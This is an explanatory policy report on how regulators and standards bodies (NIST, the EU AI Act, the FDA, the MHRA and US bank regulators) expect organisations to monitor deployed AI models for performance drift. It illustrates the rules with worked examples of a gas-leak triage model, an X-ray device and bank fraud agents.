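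In Measure 1.2, NIST recommends regularly reviewing whether the metrics still fit, and it lists data drift and changes in the operating setting among the reasons. If the company tightened its safety rules, for example, engineers would class smaller leaks as dangerous. The 98% figure from before release would then describe a different set of leaks, and the company would have to rescore the old test cases before it could make a fair comparison.

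Measure 2.4 covers monitoring AI systems in use. NIST recommends comparing a system's performance with its pre-release results, checking whether new inputs and outputs differ from those in testing, and measuring accuracy against ground truth as it becomes available. If the company replaced its phone line with a web form, the wording of the reports would change, and an alert on the inputs could warn staff before the model missed any leaks.

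In this example, the check against ground truth can miss the model's mistakes, because an engineer who visits an address from a routine report the next day may find that the gas has dispersed and record no leak. NIST advises organisations to consider feedback loops whenever performance in use differs from performance in testing, but here the loop would hide the difference. The company could get a more accurate figure by sending engineers within the hour to a random 5% of routine reports, about eight a day.

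The company also needs a way to stop using the model, which Manage 2.4 covers. NIST lists conditions that may call for this, such as a risk that exceeds the organisation's limits or a fault that nobody can fix in time. The gas company could go back to the questions its call handlers asked before it had the model, or treat every report as urgent. The second option would mean 200 urgent visits a day instead of 40, so the company has to find out in advance whether it has enough engineers. NIST also recommends keeping the records of a failure, looking for its root cause, and setting criteria for putting an updated system back into use.

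Manage 4.1 recommends a monitoring plan that includes feedback from users, a way to override the system, and rules for responding to incidents and managing changes. In the example, call handlers could change a mark from routine to urgent, and the plan would name the person who reviews those overrides each week. If the company bought the model, Manage 3.1 and 3.2 also apply. NIST treats irregular release schedules, sparse documentation and poor records of changes as warning signs in a supplier. It recommends that the buyer independently monitor any pre-trained model in the system.

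These steps are sensible, and they cover both locked models and models that a supplier updates. But an organisation can follow all of them and still set limits so loose that the model never breaches them.

NIST will update the Playbook after it finishes revising the framework, according to a notice above both chapters, which gives no date for the update. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, links to a concept note for a version of the framework on critical infrastructure. That version would presumably cover companies like the one in the example. Until NIST publishes a revision, the actions above remain its current advice.

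### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act makes similar steps compulsory for some systems. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer. In the example, a software firm would be the provider and the gas company the deployer.

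Whether the gas model counts as high-risk may depend on how the software firm describes its purpose. The preamble to the EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that a safety component is one the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for service efficiency or convenience does not qualify. A firm that sold the same model purely as a way to save engineers' driving time might therefore avoid the high-risk duties, although drift would leave the same leaks unattended.

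For systems that do qualify, Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, using data collected both before and after release. The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand. These thresholds resemble the limits in Measure 1.1, but they are legally required.

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the system to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work. A firm that trained the gas model only on phone calls from one large city would have trouble showing that its data met this requirement for a rural network whose customers use a web form. However, the article sets no interval for refreshing data, so a data set that fitted the setting at release can become outdated without an obvious breach.

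Article 15 comes closer to addressing drift. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. It also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. For example, the gas model could learn from the engineers' records, where some leaks it marked as routine appear as "no leak" because the gas had dispersed before the engineer arrived. The model would then learn that such reports are harmless and mark more of them as routine. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The same loop can arise if the firm retrains the model once a year and ships a new version, though the article's wording fits that case less clearly.

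Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The software firm could therefore describe a monthly retraining routine in its original documentation and carry it out without a new assessment.

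The definition refers to a change to the AI system, and a locked model stays the same when conditions around it change. If customers began to describe gas smells differently and the model's detection rate fell from 98% to 80%, there would be no modification and so no new assessment on that ground. Such a fall comes under the monitoring duty in Article 72, which requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that it still complies. Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan, according to the article's text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. Much of the data would have to come from the gas company, as the deployer, because the software firm can see how its model marked each report but not what the engineers found.

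### When the duties apply

The amendment that postponed these duties, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the gas model, and 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

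The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A provider that follows standards the EU has officially published is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Without such standards, each provider has to work out for itself what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means.

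The start date for monitoring is less clear. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, lists Articles 72 (monitoring) and 73 (reporting serious incidents) as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. Data Protection Report gives a single later date for the obligations on such systems. If the tracker is right, makers of these products must monitor whether their AI complies with requirements that will not bind them until 2028.

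If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without extra obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. A locked model can keep this exemption for years as it ages, but a provider that redesigns its model to correct drift could lose it. The rule may therefore discourage some of the updates that ageing models need, depending on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change of design.

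The requirement for a monitoring plan template has changed too. The original Act told the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. In the proposal that led to the amendment, which the Austrian Parliament published, the Commission suggested removing the harmonised plan to give providers more flexibility. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a Commission list of planned documents, which includes a voluntary template and guidelines on substantial modification. Providers may therefore get a template to follow, but their plans are unlikely to be easy for regulators to compare.

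### Spain's guidance and the technical standards

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published its own interpretation. Its Guide 13, which a law firm summarises on Mondaq, describes a monitoring system with four parts: software that captures indicators, a log of their values, automatic alerts, and displays for the people responsible. The guide separates continuous monitoring of these indicators from periodic tests of accuracy and speed. It lists ageing training data as one cause of performance problems. It recommends training supervisors and adapting the plan when conditions change.

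For the gas model, the share of reports marked urgent would be a good indicator to watch every day, since it needs no visit from an engineer. The weekly test would measure the share of dangerous leaks that the model caught. Tracking both is useful because the first can stay steady while the second falls. If web forms made dangerous leaks harder to recognise and harmless smells sound more alarming, the model could still mark 40 reports a day as urgent while missing more of the dangerous leaks.

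Guide 14 covers serious incidents, which providers must report within two days if critical infrastructure is involved, ten days if somebody died and fifteen days in most other cases. The duty to report begins once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident. An explosion at an address that the model had marked routine might provide such a link. A fall in the detection rate from 98% to 90% would not count as an incident until somebody connected it to a particular harm. After an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before making any change to the system that might affect the investigation, such as retraining the model.

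International standards address data drift through management procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations that develop or use AI, requires documented monitoring (Gauci, 2026, *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*), and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. But the organisation itself decides what to measure, how and when, so a certificate is evidence that the gas company follows a monitoring procedure, but only weak evidence that its model still finds leaks.

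TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, replaces occasional audits with repeated cycles of assessment, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. An organisation first gathers the laws, standards and contracts that apply to a system and turns them into metrics with thresholds that software can read. In each cycle, the software compares logs, test results and data samples with those thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. Some cycles follow a schedule, while others start after an event such as a model update, data drift or a performance anomaly. Each system has a named person responsible for deciding how to handle its risks.

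Under the data-drift trigger, a change in the world can start a new assessment even if nobody has touched the model, a case that the AI Act's definition of substantial modification leaves out. The trigger also responds to false alarms from the detectors it depends on. In the Perth hospital study, a trigger tied to the patients' main complaint would have started a new cycle almost every quarter, even in the first year, when retraining brought little benefit. Frequent assessments take little effort if software can do all the work, but not if engineers or doctors have to establish the correct answers.

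The provider can send the results to an outside auditor or assess itself. The specification is voluntary, and following it does not by itself create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### How organisations monitor in practice

In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops for NIST to examine whether organisations know how to carry out most of this advice. They found many reasons to doubt it. The barriers they list include the difficulty of detecting drift and finding good ground truth, and the cost of tracking performance over long periods. They also found a gap in setting baselines, the performance levels with which later results are compared. NIST's 2023 Playbook had recommended comparing performance before and after release, but one participant in the 2025 workshops was still asking, "Were performance baselines established?"

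Other participants described problems that better statistics would not solve. Some organisations had no plan for responding to an alert, or struggled to hire people who could interpret one. Suppliers released new versions faster than customers could check them. One participant saw no incentive for customers to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Trust was also a concern, because organisations do much of their compliance monitoring internally and have an interest in the result.

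The workshops are useful for learning what practitioners worry about, but they don't reliably show how common each problem is. Nobody recorded them, so the quotations come from notes. Two of the three were by invitation, with 33 federal staff at one and 26 outside experts at the other. The largest had 157 participants, of whom 84 described themselves as academic researchers and 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose more than one role. Attendance at the three adds up to 216, but the paper gives a total of more than 250. The 87 papers in the accompanying review include some that participants suggested, and the search ended in June 2025. The passage on detecting drift cites only one paper and two questions from participants. It shows that experts find drift hard to detect, but the tests of detectors described earlier show this more directly.

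*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 publications, 37 of them academic and 57 from other sources, such as company documentation and practitioners' writing. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it on a live system. The evidence was thinnest for generative AI, where much of it consisted of vendors' claims.

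The other tools may still work, since a company may test its tools thoroughly and never publish the results. But an organisation that wants to follow Measure 2.4 or Article 72 will seldom find independent evidence that a particular tool catches real drift in a system like its own.

Naveed and colleagues also found that software can largely automate observing a system, detecting a problem and sending an alert, but people still do much of the work of choosing what to monitor, finding the cause and deciding on a response. Most monitoring also concentrates on the model, and no publication covered a whole system from its incoming data to its effects. In the gas example, a new drop-down menu in the web form might remove details that callers used to mention, and the harm would appear in the engineers' schedule. A tool that watched only the model's outputs could raise an alert but would give staff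 little help in tracing the problem to the menu.

If the methods are immature, it is reasonable for the AI Act to postpone its duties until standards exist, but the delay also removes a reason for companies to develop and publish methods. The gas company can count missed leaks without a standard, and many other organisations that learn the true outcome within days can count their errors too.

### Duties without agreed metrics

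Gauci argues that regulators are asking for what engineers can't yet reliably deliver. The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems, but there are no agreed metrics, and companies may not know whether their efforts will satisfy an inspector. Gauci reads the NIST workshops as evidence that no validated methods exist. Rao and colleagues more mildly call such methods "nascent". Methods with known error rates do exist for conventional models whose outcomes are known promptly. Gauci's criticism applies more strongly to language models, whose answers vary even when nothing has changed.

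One reply is that a single set of metrics for all AI would be wrong for many systems, because the more harmful kind of error varies. Missing a gas leak is much worse than sending an engineer to a harmless smell, while for a spam filter it is usually worse to block a genuine email than to let junk through. The Act makes each provider declare its own metrics and accuracy levels, so that the authorities and customers can hold the provider to them.

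A provider could still choose metrics that make its system look good. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this danger, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people are under pressure to meet it, and the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get. If the software firm declared overall accuracy, a model that marked every report routine would score 95%, getting 190 of 200 reports right, but would miss every dangerous leak. Sector-specific standards could rule out such choices without imposing one metric on everyone, which is a good reason to finish them before the new dates.

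### What happens when performance falls

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, objects that none of these instruments determines whether a particular system may operate in a particular place. NIST's framework sets no thresholds or decision rules. Assessments under the AI Act are occasional and based on documents, and ISO certificates concern procedures. Saparning compares this with aviation, where an aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness to fly.

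This is a fair description of NIST's framework, but NIST has no power to ban anything, and Manage 2.4 at least requires an organisation that follows it to be ready to switch a system off. The objection is weaker against the AI Act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, deployers must suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. The EU's AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force compliance. However, the Act does not define how large a fall in accuracy counts as non-compliance.

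Saparning proposes a digital certificate for each use of an AI system, which an authority could revoke after an incident or when a model drifts. The system would receive five scores, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of audit. It could operate only if every score reached a threshold set for that country and sector. As written, this rule would exclude the safest systems, because Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm. The risk scale would have to be reversed.

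In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to clear the threshold, which is 95% for the gas model. If the model caught 69 of the 70 dangerous leaks in one week, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 92%, and the company would have to switch it off. A model that caught 98% of dangerous leaks would have to be tested on about 210 of them, or three weeks of data, to pass. A smaller company with one dangerous leak a day would need seven months to collect that much data, and the model could drift again in that time.

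Revoking a certificate also requires somebody to notice the drift. Saparning assumes that standard tests can supply the scores, but evidence from practice suggests that many systems don't yet have such tests. A power to withdraw approval would make the most difference where true outcomes are known quickly, because an authority could then act on measured errors instead of a provider's description of its procedures.

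### Updates that users can't follow

Retraining a model to correct drift can leave its users relying on outdated knowledge of its errors. Suppose the gas company's call handlers have learned that the model underrates leaks in basements, so they change those reports to urgent. The software firm then retrains the model, and the new version handles basement leaks well but underrates leaks near building sites. Its overall detection rate goes up, and nobody tells the handlers what has changed. They keep correcting the basement reports unnecessarily and trust the model on building sites, where it now makes mistakes.

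In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title term for cases in which users can't tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. They identify several causes. The developer may not have recorded what changed, or the information may sit in technical files that users never see. It may also reach users in a form they can't use in the time they have. For example, a call handler can't read release notes while a worried customer is on the line.

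The AI Act only partly addresses this. An update that is not a substantial modification needs no new assessment, but it can still change which outputs a user should trust. The gas model's new version might meet every requirement and stay within the plan that the firm described at the start. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject the simplest remedy, telling users about every change, because people would soon learn to ignore frequent notices about minor changes. The provider cannot stop updating either, because a model that never changes will no longer fit the conditions in which it is used.

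They propose thresholds for both safety and disclosure. If an update pushes a system below its safety requirements, the provider must escalate the problem or withdraw the update. If the system still meets them but changes enough to affect how people should use it, the provider tells the affected users. For smaller changes, the provider only updates its records. The call handlers would get one sentence about basements and building sites, while the company's safety manager would see the error rates for each type of report.

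The proposal depends on measuring performance for the groups of cases that matter to users, because overall accuracy would have hidden the change at building sites. Somebody must also choose those groups in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley develop the idea through argument and a medical example, but they do not test whether such notices help people judge an updated system better. A provider could test this by giving the notice to half of the call handlers and comparing how often each half corrects the model when it is wrong.

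## What medical-device and banking regulators require

The general frameworks leave each organisation to choose its own limits and metrics. Medical-device and banking regulators have dealt with changing models for longer, and they approach the problem differently. The FDA examines a product before a company may sell it, so the company needs a way to change it afterwards if drift occurs. American bank regulators rarely approve individual models. They examine the banks that use them, including whether each bank would notice if a model stopped working.

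### The cost of updating a medical device

A company that changes a device already on the US market must judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company must send the FDA a new submission before releasing the new version. Retraining a model can alter its answer for any patient, so a cautious company will often conclude that it needs to file a submission. If the company learned in March that its model had begun to miss cases, and a submission took six months to prepare and review, hospitals would keep using the declining version until September. The rule protects patients from careless updates, but it also delays repairs, and a company whose model is only slightly out of date may decide that an update isn't worth the trouble.

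In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way to shorten this delay by authorising a predetermined change control plan, which a company submits together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. In its final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, the agency recommends that each plan include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

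### One plan from start to finish

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and moves any that suggest a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. It flags 92% of collapsed lungs. The company trained it on images from two brands of scanner and expects many hospitals to buy a third brand within a few years.

The first part of the plan lists the changes, which here are retraining the software on newer images from the existing brands and extending it to the third. The company also has to say whether every hospital will get the same version or one adapted to its own patients. A promise to improve performance over time would be too vague to test. The plan could not cover teaching the software to find tumours, because that would change what the device is for.

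The protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. In this example, the company might gather X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images, and have three radiologists agree on each diagnosis. It might then release a new version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 88%. A version that flags 92% of collapsed lungs would pass if the test included 400 of them, because the interval would start at about 89%, but would fail with only 100, because the interval would start at about 87%.

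Fixing these numbers in advance stops the company from relaxing them after a disappointing result. The protocol also needs to limit repeated attempts. If an inadequate version has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck and a company tests twenty such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Small losses can also add up across updates. If the protocol allowed each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 92% to 82% without violating it. Comparing each new version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this.

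In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Suppose the third brand produces a fifth of all images. Retraining raises sensitivity on that brand from 80% to 92%, but lowers it from 92% to 90% on the other two. Overall sensitivity rises from 89.6% to 90.4%, although the device performs slightly worse at most hospitals. Testing each brand separately would reveal this, and the company could then keep the older version at hospitals that use the other two brands.

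Under the plan, a company cannot release a version that fails its tests. The law allows the FDA to require the company to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan. But a company can only plan for changes it foresees. A plan written for a sepsis model in 2018 would not have listed a new virus that changed how fever relates to sepsis. Plans are also optional, so a company may sell a locked model without one, and that model is subject to the same drift.

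### The FDA's questions about real-world performance

For devices already in use, American rules mostly concern events. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, usually within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths. In its request for comment of 30 September 2025, the FDA looked beyond single events and asked six sets of questions about how people measure performance in practice:

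- Which metrics show that a device remains safe, effective and reliable, and how do these change over time?
- What tools and methods do organisations use to monitor devices, and how do they divide the work between software and human reviewers?
- Where do the data come from, for example health records or device logs, and how do organisations deal with gaps and errors in them?
- What triggers a closer evaluation, and how do organisations respond when performance falls?
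- How do the ways clinicians use a device affect its performance, and what training or communication keeps its use safe?
- What practices have worked, what stands in the way of others, and how can monitoring protect patients' privacy?

The fourth set comes closest to a rule on drift because it concerns how large a change must be before someone should act, but the FDA did not propose a figure.

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, replied that existing quality rules already cover the matter. But the X-ray company, like the firm that sold the gas model, sees only what its software flagged. Unless hospitals send it their diagnoses, it could follow every procedure without noticing a decline in the software's performance.

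Those diagnoses cost money because clinicians have to review the records. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 2% of patients, a hospital had to check about 3,450 records to notice a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If a clinician needs two minutes for each record, one check takes 115 hours. A hospital that sees 50 patients a day would have enough records for about five checks a year, which would take roughly 600 hours, or a third of a full-time job. A hospital with ten such models would need three to four extra clinicians.

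Who should pay to monitor a device is disputed. The maker profits from the device and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it would be evaluating its own product. A hospital has less reason to overlook a fault, but a small one may not be able to spare the staff.

A body that serves many hospitals could share the work. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. ECRI already runs the network for reporting faulty medical technology, but monitoring could reveal changes in rates that individual reports can't.

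But pooling data from many hospitals doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 20 hospitals each see 50 patients a day, 2% of them ill, and one hospital's new scanner lowers the model's sensitivity there from 90% to 70%. Sensitivity across all 20 falls only to 89%. With the same error rates as before, detecting that drop would take about 5,700 ill patients, or more than nine months of data. The affected hospital's own records would reveal the problem after about 20 ill patients, in under three weeks. A surveillance system therefore has to compare each hospital with its own past. Pooled figures work better for changes that affect every site at once, such as a faulty update.

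The FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026 include final guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI-enabled devices, which it published in draft in January 2025 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Another priority is draft guidance on generative AI. These priorities are goals, and the FDA accepted comments on them until 30 November, so neither document is certain to appear on time. FDA guidance is a recommendation, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways.

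### British rules for devices in use

Great Britain put more of this duty into law. Since 16 June 2025, regulations on post-market surveillance have required every maker of a medical device to follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing data on how the device performs in use. The maker must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), most of them within 15 days. It must also report a significant rise in the frequency or severity of lesser incidents.

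Requiring companies to report trends suits drift better than requiring them to report single events, because drift changes how often errors happen. If hospitals typically reported 10 missed collapsed lungs a quarter to the X-ray company and then reported 25, the company would have to consider whether to report the rise, even if no patient came to serious harm. But like other incident records, the trend only covers misses that somebody noticed and passed on.

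In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada also published joint principles for change control plans, under which a plan should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission on the regulation of AI in health care. Its call for evidence covered how to catch problems once AI tools are in use, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health-care organisations and individuals. Respondents in the United States are divided on the same questions.

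### Fifteen years of model risk management in banks

Banks faced these problems earlier because they have long used statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7. The guidance described three parts of validating a model: checking that the design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

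The third part, outcomes analysis, compares a model's forecasts with actual results. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans and its model predicts that 3% of the borrowers, or 300 people, will default. If the model were accurate and borrowers defaulted independently, the total would usually fall between about 266 and 334, so 360 defaults would suggest that the model had become too optimistic. In practice, borrowers in one town may lose their jobs together, which makes totals far from 300 more likely even if the model is sound. The bank therefore needs to allow a wider range, which makes real drift harder to notice.

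Loans can take years to fail, so the 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures for models that predict far ahead. For example, the bank could count the borrowers who are 30 days behind on payments after three months. If, based on past data, the bank expects 100 of the 10,000 to be behind and finds 150, it has strong evidence of a problem long before most of the defaults occur. It still doesn't know whether these borrowers will default or merely pay late.

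Ongoing monitoring also covers staff overrides. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model gave a 15% risk of default. The model's estimate implies 30 defaults, but only four occur. The officers evidently have information that the model lacks. If overrides keep improving on the model's predictions, the bank should consider revising the model.

The people who check a model should be different from those who built it, or at least independent enough to criticise it. Regulators call this effective challenge, and it requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A junior analyst who finds drift but can't persuade the lending department to act would not provide effective challenge. The 2011 guidance also told banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if necessary.

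### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The basic method is unchanged. A bank should still compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes and check whether the model performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. If performance moves outside the bank's own limits, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

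The regulators also discuss risk across models, for example where several depend on the same data or assumptions. This matters for drift because a change in the economy can affect many models at once, as it did at about a third of the surveyed UK banks in 2020. A bank that reviewed each model separately might treat related failures as small, unrelated problems.

The new text gives banks more freedom in three ways. Its validation section replaces the annual review with a frequency that depends on the model, its purpose and the available data. The OCC had already told community banks, in *Model Risk Management* (2025), that they could tailor how often they validate their models and that its guidance did not require annual validation. A fixed annual review can be too slow for fraud models, because criminals adapt within weeks, and wasteful for a stable model that few decisions depend on. But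 an examiner can easily tell whether a bank has done it.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with complex models may also need it. Model risk depends on how much a bank relies on a model, and a small lender may base every decision on one purchased credit score.

The third change is the most important. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. According to a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank never checked its credit model against actual defaults, an examiner therefore can't object merely because the bank ignored the guidance, and would have to argue that the neglect was itself unsafe or broke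 a law.

When examiners don't enforce guidance as a checklist, banks can avoid producing documents nobody reads, but they are also under less pressure to look for drift before losses appear. Regulators can still act once a bank's practices are clearly dangerous, though drift usually starts with small drops in accuracy that may not meet that standard.

The guidance applies to conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions, such as sending a payment, with little or no human involvement. The agencies excluded both because these technologies are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including these kinds. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers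 have to sort out many of the concerns themselves. Regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for any tool outside the guidance, but the exclusion left the systems whose behaviour is hardest to measure with the least specific advice.

### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework that fills part of the gap. Its title uses "Super Intelligence", the new federal term for AI. The OCC wrote it for bank examiners and instructs them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It has sixteen components, including model risk management, performance monitoring and testing. The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology.

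Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for sorting banks' uses of AI into four risk tiers, including how easily somebody can reverse a decision, how far the system acts alone, and whether anyone can explain its output. An AI agent that decides which suspicious payments to release would probably belong in one of the higher-risk tiers, because a released payment may be impossible to recover. Software that drafts internal memos for staff to correct would belong in a lower one.

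The OCC allows banks to adapt the April guidance when managing model risk. A conventional credit model may stay the same for years, so one thorough validation remains useful for some time. Under the framework, Steptoe reports, one-off validation is of limited use when a system's answers vary, or when new prompts or a supplier's update change its behaviour. If the bank needed six weeks to validate the fraud agent and the supplier updated it every four, each version would be replaced before the bank had finished validating it. The bank would have to negotiate less frequent updates, test faster, or rely more on monitoring.

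Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may match its monitoring metrics and alarm thresholds to how much a system's output normally varies and how fast it changes. The framework covers average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Suppose the fraud agent makes ten mistakes a day, of which nine delay a genuine payment and one releases a fraudulent transfer of $40,000. After an update it makes eight mistakes a day, but three of them release fraudulent transfers of that size. Its accuracy rises from 99.5% to 99.6%, so an alarm based on average accuracy would not go off, even though the daily loss triples to $120,000.

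Human supervision can fail when reviewers have too many decisions to check. An employee who had to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the OCC warns against approval volumes that leave too little time to intervene. Reviewers may also need the expertise, information and authority to reject an action or halt the system. The article mentions controls for AI agents, including limits on how many actions they can take in a given time, automatic cut-offs and tested fallback procedures.

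The range, rigour and frequency of testing may depend on how much is at stake. Methods include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, and using a second language model to judge its answers. Red-teaming suits the fraud agent because criminals will look for its weaknesses. It is less useful for estimating how often the agent errs on ordinary payments, which requires a random sample of those payments. The bank also has to check the second model's judgments against human decisions, because that model can drift too.

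The OCC also addresses changes in use, which it calls scope drift. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a bank may treat activity outside an approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if staff began to use the fraud agent to decide which customers to drop, the bank would have evidence of its accuracy on payments but not on customers. This could happen without any change in the model or the payment data.

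The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown points out that its wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) nevertheless warns that examiners may refer to it in upcoming inspections. This is plausible because the OCC wrote the framework for examiners to use, although law firms have a reason to stress such warnings because they sell compliance advice. Banks will probably prepare answers to the framework's questions. The framework applies only to institutions that the OCC supervises, and state bank supervisors published their own in September 2026.

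### Who looks, how often, and who can stop a system

| | US medical devices | Conventional models in US banks | Generative and agentic AI in OCC-supervised banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | The maker; hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | The bank, including for models it buys | The bank, with examiners reviewing its controls |
| How often | No fixed interval | No fixed interval; at least once a year until April 2026 | No fixed interval; more closely where a failure would do more harm |
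| What triggers action | A complaint, a reported injury, or a decline the maker detects | A result outside limits the bank has set | A result outside the bank's limits, a material change, or use outside the approved purpose |
| Who can stop the system | The hospital or the maker; the FDA can order a recall if serious harm is likely | The bank; regulators can act against unsafe practices | The bank, through staff or an automatic cut-off; regulators can act against unsafe practices |

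Banks have an advantage in detecting drift because the organisation using the model usually also learns the outcome. A bank knows which borrowers repaid, though not whether the applicants it rejected would have. In medicine, the maker has the duty to monitor, but the hospital has most of the evidence. A bank that buys a model from a supplier has some of the same difficulty, because it may not see the code or training data. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, it should still validate and monitor the model. A similar expectation for hospitals would give the duty to the organisation that has the diagnoses, but the work would take staff time, and hospitals could charge the maker for it only if a contract allowed it.

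None of the three columns contains a number at which anyone must act. The FDA can authorise a change control plan with exact limits, but those limits determine whether a new version may replace the old one, not when the old one has become too poor to keep. A company could be barred from releasing a retrained X-ray model that reached 87% instead of the required 88%, while hospitals kept using a version that had fallen to 80%. Applying the same limit to both versions would avoid this, provided the company measured them on the same recent X-rays.

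Regulators also need evidence before they can stop a system. The FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm. A missed collapsed lung can kill, so a large fall in sensitivity might meet that test, but the agency would first need diagnoses from the hospitals to show this. Bank examiners can ask a bank for its default records directly. Since April 2026, however, they can't cite the guidance's recommendation as grounds for criticising a bank that has never compared those records with its model's forecasts.
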